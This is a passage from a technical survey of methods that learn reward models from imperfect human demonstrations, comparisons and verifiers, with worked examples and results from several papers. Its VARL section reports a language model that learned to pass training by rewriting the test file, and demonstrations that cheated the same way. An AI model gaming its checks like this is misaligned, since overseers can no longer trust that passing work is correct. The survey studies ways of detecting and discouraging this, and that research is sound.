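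Kim and colleagues also construct a case in which correct rankings lead T-REX to the wrong reward. There are three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the middle one, and the last always takes the worst. The data only include comparisons between the last demonstrator and each of the other three. Because two of these comparisons mainly favour the middle action, T-REX gives that action all of the reward. The data leave out the most useful comparison, which is between the best demonstrator and a middling one. Adding one such comparison gives the best action about 87% of the reward and the middle action 13%.

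A developer who knows whether each feature makes behaviour better or worse can use that knowledge in place of a ranking. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Syed and Schapire that this knowledge makes it possible to find a policy guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. With a method such as PARED, for example, the developer could require the reward to rise with helpfulness. The proof applies to rewards that are weighted sums of hand-written features, so the developer still faces the problem of choosing a complete list of features.

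### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

A developer who can't rank the demonstrations may know who wrote each one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) estimate each person's expertise along with the reward, so that more reliable demonstrators have more influence. The separate noise levels discussed earlier are a simple version of this approach, which works when reliable people are more consistent than unreliable ones.

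This pattern does not hold when specialists share an error. Suppose there are five equally common tasks, each with one right answer and one popular wrong answer. Each of five specialists knows how to do one task and gives the popular wrong answer to the other four. If each specialist answers every task once, 5 of the 25 answers are right.

We can now fit one noise level per person, using the same reward gap for every task. If right answers have the higher reward, the best fit treats all 25 answers as coin tosses, with a log-probability of −17.3. The log-probability rises to −12.5 if wrong answers have the higher reward. The fit therefore assigns the higher reward to wrong answers, and all five specialists appear equally skilled at producing them.

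### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

Kim and colleagues instead ask the developer for an upper bound ε_k on the suboptimality of each demonstrator k. Their method then keeps every reward consistent with all the bounds, and it doesn't need a formula for how people make mistakes.

To write this down, let d be a policy's occupancy measure, its share of time on each state-action pair, and let r list the rewards for the same pairs. The policy's average reward is r · d. Its suboptimality is

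SubOpt(r, d) = (highest average reward of any policy under r) − r · d

A reward is feasible if its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, and SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator. Without the fixed sum, any reward could satisfy the bounds if it were scaled down enough.

Checking these conditions seems to require finding the best policy for every possible reward. Linear programming avoids this by introducing a value v(s) for each state and requiring

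v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · (average v of the next state), for every state s and action a

(1 − γ) · (average v of the starting state) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator k

The top line makes v(s) at least as large as the total discounted reward any policy could collect from s. Multiplying by 1 − γ converts this total into an average, so the bottom line guarantees that demonstrator k is within ε_k of the best policy. The constraints are linear in r and v, so standard software can find both together.

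Each demonstrator rules out the rewards under which their suboptimality would exceed the declared bound. The method keeps the rewards that no demonstrator rules out, and these form the feasible set. A new demonstrator shrinks the set if they rule out a reward still in it, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. The set shrinks if the new bound is below α/N, where N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. This condition is very strict. With the bound of 0.1 used in their grid world, it could hold only if earlier demonstrators had visited fewer than ten pairs.

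### Five specialists and one shared error

The five specialists provide a useful test of this method. There are ten possible answers, two for each task. Let the true reward give 0.2 to each right answer, and let a mistaken reward give 0.2 to each popular wrong answer. Every task makes up a fifth of the total, so the results are:

| Reward | Best policy earns | Each specialist earns | Suboptimality |
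|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5/25 | 1/25 | 4/25 |
| Reward for the shared error | 5/25 | 4/25 | 1/25 |

The developer has to set each bound to at least 4/25, or 0.16, to keep the true reward feasible, but the reward for the error is then feasible too. If the developer lowers the bounds to 0.1, the method excludes the true reward and still keeps the reward for the error.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and gradually tightening them while monitoring validation performance. In this example, tightening would rule out the true reward first, and only a validation test that measured whether answers were right would reveal the problem.

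The bounds rule out some wrong rewards. A reward that favours only the first task's right answer makes the other four specialists 0.2 suboptimal, so bounds of 0.16 exclude it. Among rewards that favour only right answers, only the one that treats all five tasks equally satisfies these bounds.

Adding one good demonstrator can also exclude the reward for the error, which the specialists cannot do. Suppose a writer is right 99% of the time on every task and has a bound of 0.002. This writer is 0.198 suboptimal under the reward for the error. That exceeds the bound, so the method excludes that reward, however many poor demonstrators there are. Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy fit lacks this protection, since enough bad demonstrators can reverse it even when one is nearly perfect and the noise levels come from the declared bounds.

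The same feature makes the method vulnerable to a single false bound. If the developer declares that a writer who is always wrong is at most 0.002 suboptimal, the method rules out the true reward.

### When recovery is guaranteed

Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about the gap between the feasible set and the policy that is optimal under the true reward, whose occupancy measure is d\*. The gap is the largest suboptimality of d\* under any feasible reward, so if it is zero, every feasible reward makes that policy optimal. Both theorems assume that the declared bounds don't exclude the true reward.

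The closeness theorem applies when the demonstrators, or some weighted mixture of them, behave almost optimally:

gap ≤ min (‖d − d\*‖₁ + ε)

Here d and ε are the weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancy measures and bounds, the minimum is over all possible weights, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The writer who is right 99% of the time gives a limit of 0.02 + 0.002 = 0.022. Any mixture of the five specialists is wrong 80% of the time, which gives a limit of 1.6 + 0.16 = 1.76. The second limit is uninformative because the gap in this example can't exceed 0.2.

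The coverage theorem doesn't need a near-optimal demonstrator. Take any reward r̃ under which d\* is more than δ suboptimal. The theorem requires some demonstrator k, and some reward r′ that makes d\* optimal, such that

(r̃ − r′) · (d\* − d_k) > 0 and ε_k − δ ≤ SubOpt(r′, d_k) ≤ ε_k

If this holds for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ. The condition on the left means that changing the reward from r′ to r̃ increases the truly best policy's lead over demonstrator k. The condition on the right means that k's declared bound is nearly exact under r′. The proof divides the demonstrator's suboptimality into three parts:

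SubOpt(r̃, d_k) = SubOpt(r̃, d\*) + (r̃ − r′) · (d\* − d_k) + SubOpt(r′, d_k)

The first part is more than δ, the second is more than zero, and the third is at least ε_k − δ. Their sum exceeds ε_k, so demonstrator k's bound rules out r̃.

This reasoning fails for the shared error. Under the mistaken reward, the truly best policy gets a reward of 0 and each specialist gets 4/25, so the policy's lead over each specialist is −4/25. Under any r′ that makes the policy optimal, its lead is at least zero. Changing from r′ to the mistaken reward therefore reduces the lead over every specialist, so the theorem's condition can't hold. The theorem needs more coverage than the specialists provide, even though together they cover every right answer.

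A feasible reward may not be useful, even when the gap is zero. A constant reward makes all policies optimal and always satisfies the bounds, so the method still needs a way to choose among feasible rewards.

### Choosing a reward with a baseline

As mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest above a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse. In symbols, this reward maximises

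r · (average d of the demonstrators − d of the baseline)

A constant reward scores zero, so the method avoids it whenever another feasible reward scores higher. In the five-task example, the choice depends on how often the baseline is right:

| Baseline's right answers | Score of true reward | Score of reward for the error | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | −0.04 | True reward |
| 10% | 0.02 | −0.02 | True reward |
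| 20% | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 50% | −0.06 | 0.06 | Reward for the error |

The result changes at 20% because that is the specialists' average accuracy. The method selects exactly the true reward when the baseline is always wrong and the bounds are 0.16, but it selects one that rewards the errors when the baseline is right half the time. The developer must therefore know that the baseline is less accurate than the demonstrators, which is information about which answers are right.

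When there is no natural baseline, Kim and colleagues suggest one that chooses every action equally often, which is the 50% row in this example. Having more possible answers would not solve the problem, because this baseline subtracts the same amount from each answer's score, so the demonstrators' most common answer still scores highest.

The earlier log-ratio formula depends on its reference model in the same way. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the specialists' right answers get a reward of ln(0.2/0.01), or 3.00, and their wrong answers get ln(0.8/0.99), or −0.21. If it is right half the time, the right answers get −0.92 and the wrong ones get 0.47. Comparing the specialists with a bad enough reference model can therefore identify the right answers without any suboptimality bounds.

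Kim and colleagues also propose an optional penalty on actions that no demonstrator took. The penalty helps rule out uninformative rewards in a small grid. It could be harmful for text, since most good answers are ones that no demonstrator wrote.

### What the experiments tested

Kim and colleagues tested their own method in the same grid world where maximum-entropy IRL did poorly, and again measured how suboptimal the truly best policy was under the recovered reward. When each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, this suboptimality, averaged over 20 random maps, fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty. The twenty included an optimal demonstrator, because the final one knew every shortcut.

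In the harder test, each demonstrator had one shortcut, different from the others'. Suboptimality fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum-entropy result stayed near 0.55. This is the best evidence that the method can combine partial knowledge, but a constant reward would have scored zero, the best possible score, on the same measure. Training a new policy on each reward and measuring its performance under the true reward would have been a stronger test.

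The grid world may also be easier than the five-task example. Every demonstrator heads for the same goal, so a reward for reaching it explains all their routes, including the slow ones. In the five-task example, no shared goal explains the specialists' wrong answers. Kim and colleagues don't say which baseline policy they used in the grid, so it is unclear how much that choice contributed to the result.

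Their language-model experiment used the five one-tool programs described earlier, on arithmetic problems that required one to five tool calls. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score answers from 2,000 training problems. Over ten runs, it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for the maximum-entropy method. This rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five.

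This experiment avoided the problem of the shared error because of how Kim and colleagues built the baseline. They took each correct answer and replaced every tool name with the same dummy call that the specialists used. A specialist therefore differed from the baseline only where it was right, so comparing the two identified the correct calls directly. This corresponds to the 0% row of the table. A pretrained model used as the baseline would rarely make mistakes that match the specialists' so closely.

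The maximum-entropy method had no such baseline or reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the suboptimality bounds. It also used the same fixed noise level for every demonstrator in both experiments, so neither experiment tested the kind of skill estimation that Beliaev and Pedarsani propose. In the language-model version, the training loss penalised violations of the bounds instead of forbidding them, so the recovery theorems don't strictly apply.

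The win rate is also only a proxy for a good reward. Kim and colleagues did not train a language model on the recovered reward to see whether the model solved more problems. They chose the test's incorrect tool names from the available tools, so the test apparently never compared a correct call with the dummy call, the one mistake all the demonstrators shared.

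## What do comparisons and automatic checks add?

People who write a popular misconception may still recognise the right answer when they see both. Suppose demonstrators give the right answer to a two-choice question 20% of the time. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, the reward inferred from their demonstrations is 1.39 lower for the right answer than for the misconception. If the same people choose the right answer in 70% of direct comparisons, the reward inferred with the Bradley-Terry formula is 0.85 higher for the right answer.

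An answer's popularity matters less in comparisons than in demonstrations, because each comparison is between two answers that already exist. If few pairs include the right answer, the estimate of its reward is less precise but not biased downwards. Like ranked demonstrations, comparisons can be informative even when both answers are poor. If two programs crash, choosing the one that gets further gives evidence about what makes a program better.

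A comparison provides no evidence about anything the two answers have in common. If two summaries give the same wrong date, choosing between them won't teach a reward model to check dates. An automatic check can catch an error that every labeller makes, but only if someone has written a test for it.

### Random mistakes in the labels

The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some inconsistency. In Zeng and colleagues' derivation, a labeller perceives each answer's reward plus a random error, then picks the answer that seems better. Labellers who choose the better of two answers 90% of the time fit this model if the answers' rewards differ by ln 9, or about 2.20.

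Now suppose that wrong clicks reverse 20% of the labels at random. The better answer wins in

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of the recorded comparisons, and the inferred gap falls to 1.05. It keeps its sign, as it would at any error rate below 50%. But random errors shrink large gaps more than small ones:

| True preference for the better answer | Recorded preference | True gap | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
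| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If 20% of labels are reversed, an answer can win at most 80% of its comparisons, so the score gap between two directly compared answers can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. A slightly rude answer and a dangerous one may then receive similar scores. Comparing answers of nearly equal quality also takes about 2.8 times as many labels to reach the same confidence.

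A developer who knows the error rate e can include it in the loss:

loss = −log[(1 − e) · σ(gap) + e · σ(−gap)]

Here σ(z) means 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the gap is the reward of the answer marked as better minus the reward of the other. With e = 0.2, the gap that best fits the 74% figure is again 2.20. But the result is sensitive to e, with a gap of 1.39 if we assume 10% errors and 3.89 if we assume 25%.

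This correction can't remove a bias that labellers share. If the worse answer is longer and labellers' preference for length adds three units to its score, the gap falls from 2.20 to −0.80, and they choose the better answer only 31% of the time.

Disagreement between labellers can produce the same results as random error. Suppose 80% of labellers choose A nine times out of ten, while the other 20% choose B nine times out of ten. A again wins 74% of comparisons. A developer who corrects for 20% random errors recovers the majority's preference and discards the minority's as mistakes. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs several labels from each person and a record of who labelled each pair.

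### Allowing each label its own error

Developers rarely know the error rate. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, therefore give every comparison i its own error term δᵢ:

P(label i) = σ(gap + δᵢ)

Training chooses the rewards and the error terms together, with a penalty of λ|δᵢ| on each term. The penalty keeps most terms at zero, which reflects an assumption that only a few labels are corrupt. For a given reward model, the best value has a simple form:

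δᵢ = max[ln(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0]

The error terms limit how much any one label can influence the reward model. Without them, a label's weight in the gradient is 1 − σ(gap), so a label that contradicts the current rewards by three units has a weight of 0.95, while one that agrees with them by three units has a weight of 0.05. With the error terms, no weight can exceed λ. Setting λ = 0.3 reduces the first weight to 0.3 and leaves the second unchanged.

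The developer still has to choose λ, and the right choice depends on the noise. In the 74% example, λ = 0.28 recovers a gap of about 2.2. But on clean labels, where the better answer wins 90% of the time, the same setting overestimates the gap at about 3.4, because it treats ordinary inconsistency as corruption. A shared bias causes a worse problem. If most labels reflect it, the correct labels contradict the fitted reward, so the method limits their influence.

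Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered rewards shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons, n, grows, provided the number of corrupt labels grows more slowly than n. A constant 20% error rate doesn't meet this condition. The theorem also sets λ to 1/n in an objective that averages the losses but sums the penalties. At that setting, a nonzero error term always raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss, so every δᵢ is zero and the method reduces to ordinary fitting. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't show that the error terms help.

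Bukharin and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, using labels that they computed from the true reward and then corrupted in several ways. In one case, the simulated labeller gave later moments in a clip more weight than earlier ones. The method beat ordinary preference training on all three robots under every kind of corruption. It also improved on DPO when the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogue and summaries, with Claude 3 as the judge, both with the original labels and after they reversed some at random. They take the gain on the original labels as a sign that those datasets contain some errors, but it could also mean that limiting the influence of surprising labels reduces overfitting.

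### Labels from a weaker judge

A labeller may know less than the model that learns from the labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training stronger GPT models on labels from weaker ones. On standard language tasks, the stronger models usually outperformed the weaker ones, which can happen when the weaker model's mistakes are hard to predict.

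Reward modelling was much less successful. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred, the students typically closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on the true labels. If the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the strong model 70%, the student would reach about 61%. A capable student can learn both the task and the supervisor's predictable mistakes, so adding capacity doesn't remove a bias that comes from the labels.

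### Fitting one reward to both kinds of data

The standard pipeline uses demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, instead fit a single reward to both. Their method, AIHF (Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback), alternates between improving the policy under the current reward and updating the reward in the direction

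w · [gradient of r on a demonstration − gradient of r on the model's answer] + [1 − σ(gap)] · [gradient of r on the preferred answer − gradient of r on the rejected answer]

The combined method adds the IRL update from earlier sections to the ordinary preference update, where w sets the weight of the demonstrations.

To see how this differs from the pipeline, consider a question with two possible answers, a neutral reference model and β = 1. Li and colleagues show that the pipeline adds the reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward implied by the comparisons, however much data lies behind each. Joint learning, with w = 1 for each demonstration, pools the counts:

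| Demonstrations | Comparisons | Right answers, pipeline | Right answers, joint learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of which 900 are right | 10, of which 2 favour the right answer | 69% | 89% |
| 1,000, of which 200 are right | 100, of which 90 favour the right answer | 69% | 26% |

In the top row, a few bad comparisons do much less damage under joint learning. In the bottom row, many bad demonstrations outweigh a smaller number of good comparisons. The developer could fix this by reducing w below about 0.13, but would have to know that the demonstrations were less reliable than the comparisons.

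The experiments resemble the top row more than the bottom one. For one set, Li and colleagues used Anthropic-HH for both kinds of data. They selected 10,000 of the preferred answers, which language models had written, as demonstrations, then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. An existing reward model scored the results:

| Method | With 5,000 comparisons | With 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
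| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SPIN (demonstrations only) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Standard pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

Doubling the number of comparisons helped the pipeline far more than it helped AIHF, which suggests that AIHF learned much of what it needed from the demonstrations. But those demonstrations were already preferred answers, so the test shows what good demonstrations add when comparisons are scarce.

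In the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the demonstrations came from UltraChat and were written by OpenAI's models. AIHF averaged 64.75% on six standard tests, compared with 63.19% for DPO and 59.46% for the starting model. Its reward model scored 72.6% on RewardBench, against 71.2% for one trained only on comparisons. All of that improvement came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. In a simplified version without a separate reward model, reducing w from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the six-test average from 63.46% to 64.28%, so giving demonstrations more weight didn't help, even though a strong chatbot wrote them.

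Li and colleagues tested comparisons between poor attempts in a robot experiment. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, while the comparisons involved only low- and medium-quality behaviour. On the HalfCheetah robot, the average return was 7,226 for rejected attempts, 9,434 for preferred ones and 11,635 for demonstrations. The standard pipeline began by copying the good demonstrations but improved little when it trained on a reward learned from the poorer attempts. AIHF began with a random policy and did better, because its reward was also fitted to the demonstrations. Comparisons between poor attempts can show which way is better without showing what good behaviour looks like. Li and colleagues didn't test good comparisons with poor demonstrations.

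### Counting every demonstration as a win

A developer who has no labelled comparisons can construct them from demonstrations. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), which assumes that a demonstration is better than anything the model writes. SPIN makes a similar assumption, but DITTO is designed for people who supply fewer than ten demonstrations.

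After a short round of SFT, the model answers each demonstration's prompt several times. DPO then trains it on pairs of responses. In 70% of the pairs, a demonstration is preferred to an answer from the current model, and in 20%, to an answer from an earlier version. In the other 10%, an answer from a newer version is preferred to one from an older version. The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

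Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on the writing of 20 people, half from a collection of emails and blog posts and half from news articles. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model seven demonstrations from each author. GPT-4 then judged which of two new texts sounded more like that author. The table shows average win rates against all the other methods:

| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
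|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |

In a separate study, 16 people each provided four emails, which they could write from scratch or edit from GPT-4's drafts. They typically changed nearly half of a draft. When the same people compared emails from different methods blind, DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5% of its.

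These tasks suit DITTO because the demonstrator sets the standard. An author's own writing is the best example of that author's style. On factual questions, however, a demonstration can be worse than the model's answer. In the earlier example, demonstrators are right 45% of the time, always make the same mistake otherwise, and teach a model that is right 60% of the time. If a developer pairs a random demonstration with a random model answer, only the demonstration is right in 18% of pairs, and only the model is right in 33%. DITTO labels the demonstration as better in both cases, so 65% of the pairs with exactly one right answer teach the model the misconception. The comparisons between versions can then make the problem worse, since they assume that each new version is an improvement.

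Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can surpass the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls far enough short of the best achievable policy and training brings the model close enough to that policy. This result is hard to reconcile with the method's premise that the demonstrator already earns at least as much reward as any other policy. The proof doesn't show how comparisons that always favour the demonstrator would teach the model to avoid the demonstrator's mistakes.

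DITTO also fails in narrower ways. Its win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model generated all its answers at the start of training, and to 45.8% when the researchers updated the reference model in every round, as SPIN does. Training for more than six rounds made the results worse, probably through overfitting. The trained models forgot some general skills and often refused to write programs. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that demonstration quality matters too, but didn't vary it.

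A side experiment also shows a weakness of real comparisons. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of answers from the original Mistral model. Training on those 500 comparisons did not narrow the gap with DITTO, which used only the four demonstrations. Neither answer in a typical pair resembled what the researcher wanted, so choosing between them was uninformative. Comparisons worked better when the answers came from a model first trained to imitate the demonstrations, but even 500 of them weren't enough to match DITTO. The experiment involved only one person with a particular style in mind, and a labeller checking facts might need far fewer comparisons.

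### Asking about what the demonstrations leave open

Comparisons are most useful when they concern something the demonstrations left unclear. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to robots. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee might reliably keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot can then ask about the distance from people, instead of asking for another demonstration from someone who has already struggled to show it.

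The reward in their experiments is a weighted sum of known features. An existing method sorts the features into those whose weights can be estimated well from the demonstrations, those whose weights remain uncertain, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-estimated weights, discards its estimates for the uncertain ones, and assumes the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero. It then chooses the pair of movements whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The method can also show the person which features to concentrate on.

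In simulation, programs gave the robot ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the relevant features. Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the movements the robot ranked highest. After five comparisons, this reward was 13.0% higher on average than with a standard method that also chose informative questions but trusted all demonstrations equally. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

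Twelve people then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks under each version of the method. Discarding the unreliable estimates and telling people what to look at each improved the recovered reward, and doing both helped more than the two separate effects added together. But the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify them from people's own demonstrations. In the simulations, telling people to look only at the neglected features eventually became a handicap, because their answers no longer showed how to balance those features against the others.

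Applying this to language models would require a reliable way to find the open questions. The existing method looks for features that vary in the demonstrations. If annotators handle a feature consistently but wrongly, the method could treat it as well taught, and the robot would never ask about it. A developer would also need a list of relevant features, which is much harder to write for an essay than for a coffee cup.

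### Multiplying a verifier's result by a critic's score

*Right in the Right Way* uses demonstrations for the qualities that a verifier can't measure. Its method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), gives each answer the reward

r = V · D

where V is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it fails, and D is the critic's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. A correct answer that looks like a demonstration might earn 0.8, and a correct but odd-looking one 0.2. An incorrect answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

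If the reward used the critic's usual log-ratio instead of D, an answer could earn less for passing the verifier than for failing it. When D is 0.2, for example, the log-ratio is −1.39, while a failing answer earns 0. Multiplying V by D also works better than adding them when an answer games the verifier. Once the critic scores that answer near zero, its reward under V · D falls almost to zero, but V + D would still give it at least 1.

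The first application was bug fixing. The demonstrations were human-written corrected versions of faulty Python programs from programming competitions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 22,000 of them, with unit tests as the verifier, and tested it on another 500. VARL raised the share of working fixes from 50% to 65%, about as much as training with the verifier alone. But the model trained only with the verifier tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as people's.

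Training with the critic alone produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy. It is harder to tell from the text whether an edit works than how large it is. The verifier therefore supplied information that the critic hadn't learned from 22,000 human fixes.

The second task was fiction. The demonstrations were 25,000 stories people had posted on Reddit, selected for high reader scores, and the learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Stories can't be checked objectively, so the verifier was a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which passed a generated story if it rated that story above the human one. GPT-5.5 made the same kind of comparison for the final evaluation. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's ratings alone gave a slightly higher win rate but made the stories much more alike. More than half of these stories had an ominous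 tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories.

Training went very differently depending on whether the critic read raw stories or summaries. With raw stories, the critic exploited length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Rewards were higher and steadier with summaries, which Gemini wrote under headings such as plot, characters, coherence and style. Gemini was instructed to assess originality and emotional impact as well as describe the story, so the critic learned partly from Gemini's assessments. Gemini was also the judge during training. GPT-5.5's verdicts are a more independent check, though GPT-5.5 is also a language model.

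### A verifier that the model can cheat

For the third task, the researchers used a verifier with a known flaw. Countdown-Code is a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. Its instructions are to change only the solution, but during training the verifier runs whatever test file the model returns, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. The researchers used the original test to measure true accuracy. They measured cheating by how much more often answers passed the returned test than the original one.

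The language model o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first copied these demonstrations through SFT and then trained with reinforcement learning. With the verifier alone, the model learned to edit the test instead of doing the arithmetic. Its cheating rate stayed above 96% whether the KL penalty for straying from the SFT model had a weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With VARL, the cheating rate was 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as that of a model trained with the original test.

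*Right in the Right Way* argues that the KL penalty fails because it works token by token, whereas cheating is a property of the whole answer. The penalty's small size may be enough to explain the failure. Suppose the SFT model cheats in 5% of its answers to some puzzle. If it learns to cheat every time, its KL divergence from the reference model is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. With a KL weight of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.03, while each answer that passes earns a reward of 1. A much larger penalty could discourage cheating, but it would also discourage learning to solve puzzles that the model usually gets wrong.

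The critic could work despite the cheating demonstrations because it responds to differences in frequency. The table shows the rewards that an ideal critic would give if it could see only whether a passing answer cheated:

| Demonstrations that cheat | Model's passing answers that cheat | Reward for cheating | Reward for solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
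| 10% | 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 96% | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |

When almost all of the model's answers cheat and only a tenth of the demonstrations do, cheating is strong evidence that the model wrote the answer. Honest solutions then receive about ten times as much reward as cheating ones. In training, cheating rose at around step 30, then fell almost to zero, as one would expect if the critic had learned to recognise it.

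The ideal critic doesn't explain why cheating fell as far as 1%, because it would favour cheating again once the model cheated less often than the demonstrators. The actual critic may have continued to associate cheating with the model because half of the model answers used to train it were sampled at random from the model's whole history, including the period when the model cheated often. The model may also have rewritten the test differently from o4-mini, which would let the critic penalise the model's rewrites without penalising o4-mini's. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

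If 60% of the demonstrations showed cheating, where the answer rewrote the test instead of solving the puzzle, an ideal critic would reward an honest model for cheating more often, and the flawed verifier would pass the cheating answers. The researchers didn't test a case where most demonstrations showed cheating, and they say only that the critic can discourage cheating when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour. A verifier that ran the original test would give every cheating answer a reward of zero, whatever share of the demonstrations showed cheating.

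## How is the reliability of a recovered reward tested?

The quickest way to test a learned reward is to score some saved answers and count how often the better ones score higher than the worse ones. The most demanding way is to train a model on the reward and read what it writes. A bad reward can pass the quick test because saved answers rarely include the kind a model produces when it is trained to get high scores.

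### Picking the better answer

The easiest held-out test for a reward learned from demonstrations is whether it scores new demonstrations above a model's answers. This test can measure who wrote an answer more than how good the answer is. PARED's critics did well on it but were much less useful for choosing among answers. A better test needs answers labeled for quality.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the RewardBench test that Zeng and colleagues used on their learned rewards. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. To label the answers, programs checked whether they followed instructions such as avoiding the letter u, people checked every mathematics example, and two language models had to agree on whether an answer was factually accurate.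 The sixth area uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without a strong preference among the right ones.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the old one. The best model in the 2025 comparison averaged 84.1% overall but scored 66.3% on precise instructions. Some researchers now use part of the benchmark for development and the rest for testing. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, uses 500 cases to improve the instructions it gives to language-model judges and tests the judges on another 1,263.

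A reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to how well it chooses among answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick from 16 answers by one 8-billion-parameter model, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The quality of the chosen answers correlated with the benchmark score at 0.87.

RewardBench 2 is a much weaker guide to reinforcement learning. In training runs with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the worst ones, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers produced worse policies because the reward model and the policy had started from different models, even closely related ones, or because the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward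 model instead of using the model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after training.

### Why an accurate reward can train a model badly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a simple policy has one adjustable number per answer and produces two answers to a prompt equally often. The gradient is then 0.5 × 0.5 × the gap between the two scores. A reward model that separates the answers by 1 gives a gradient of 0.25, and one that separates them by 0.01 gives 0.0025. Both rank the answers correctly, but training with the second starts a hundred times more slowly.

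Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Reward variance measures how much the scores of a policy's own answers to a prompt differ. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount scales as this variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. Multiplying every score by 100 would solve the two-answer example, but it wouldn't help if most of the reward model's range separated answers that the policy almost never writes.

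They tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with an existing reward model standing in for the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers for training five other reward models, which differed in how many of their pairs came from the policy. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking exactly but squeezed the scores together. Razin and colleagues put all the rewards on a common scale. Four of the six are in the table:

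| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half of the pairs from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| No pairs from the policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

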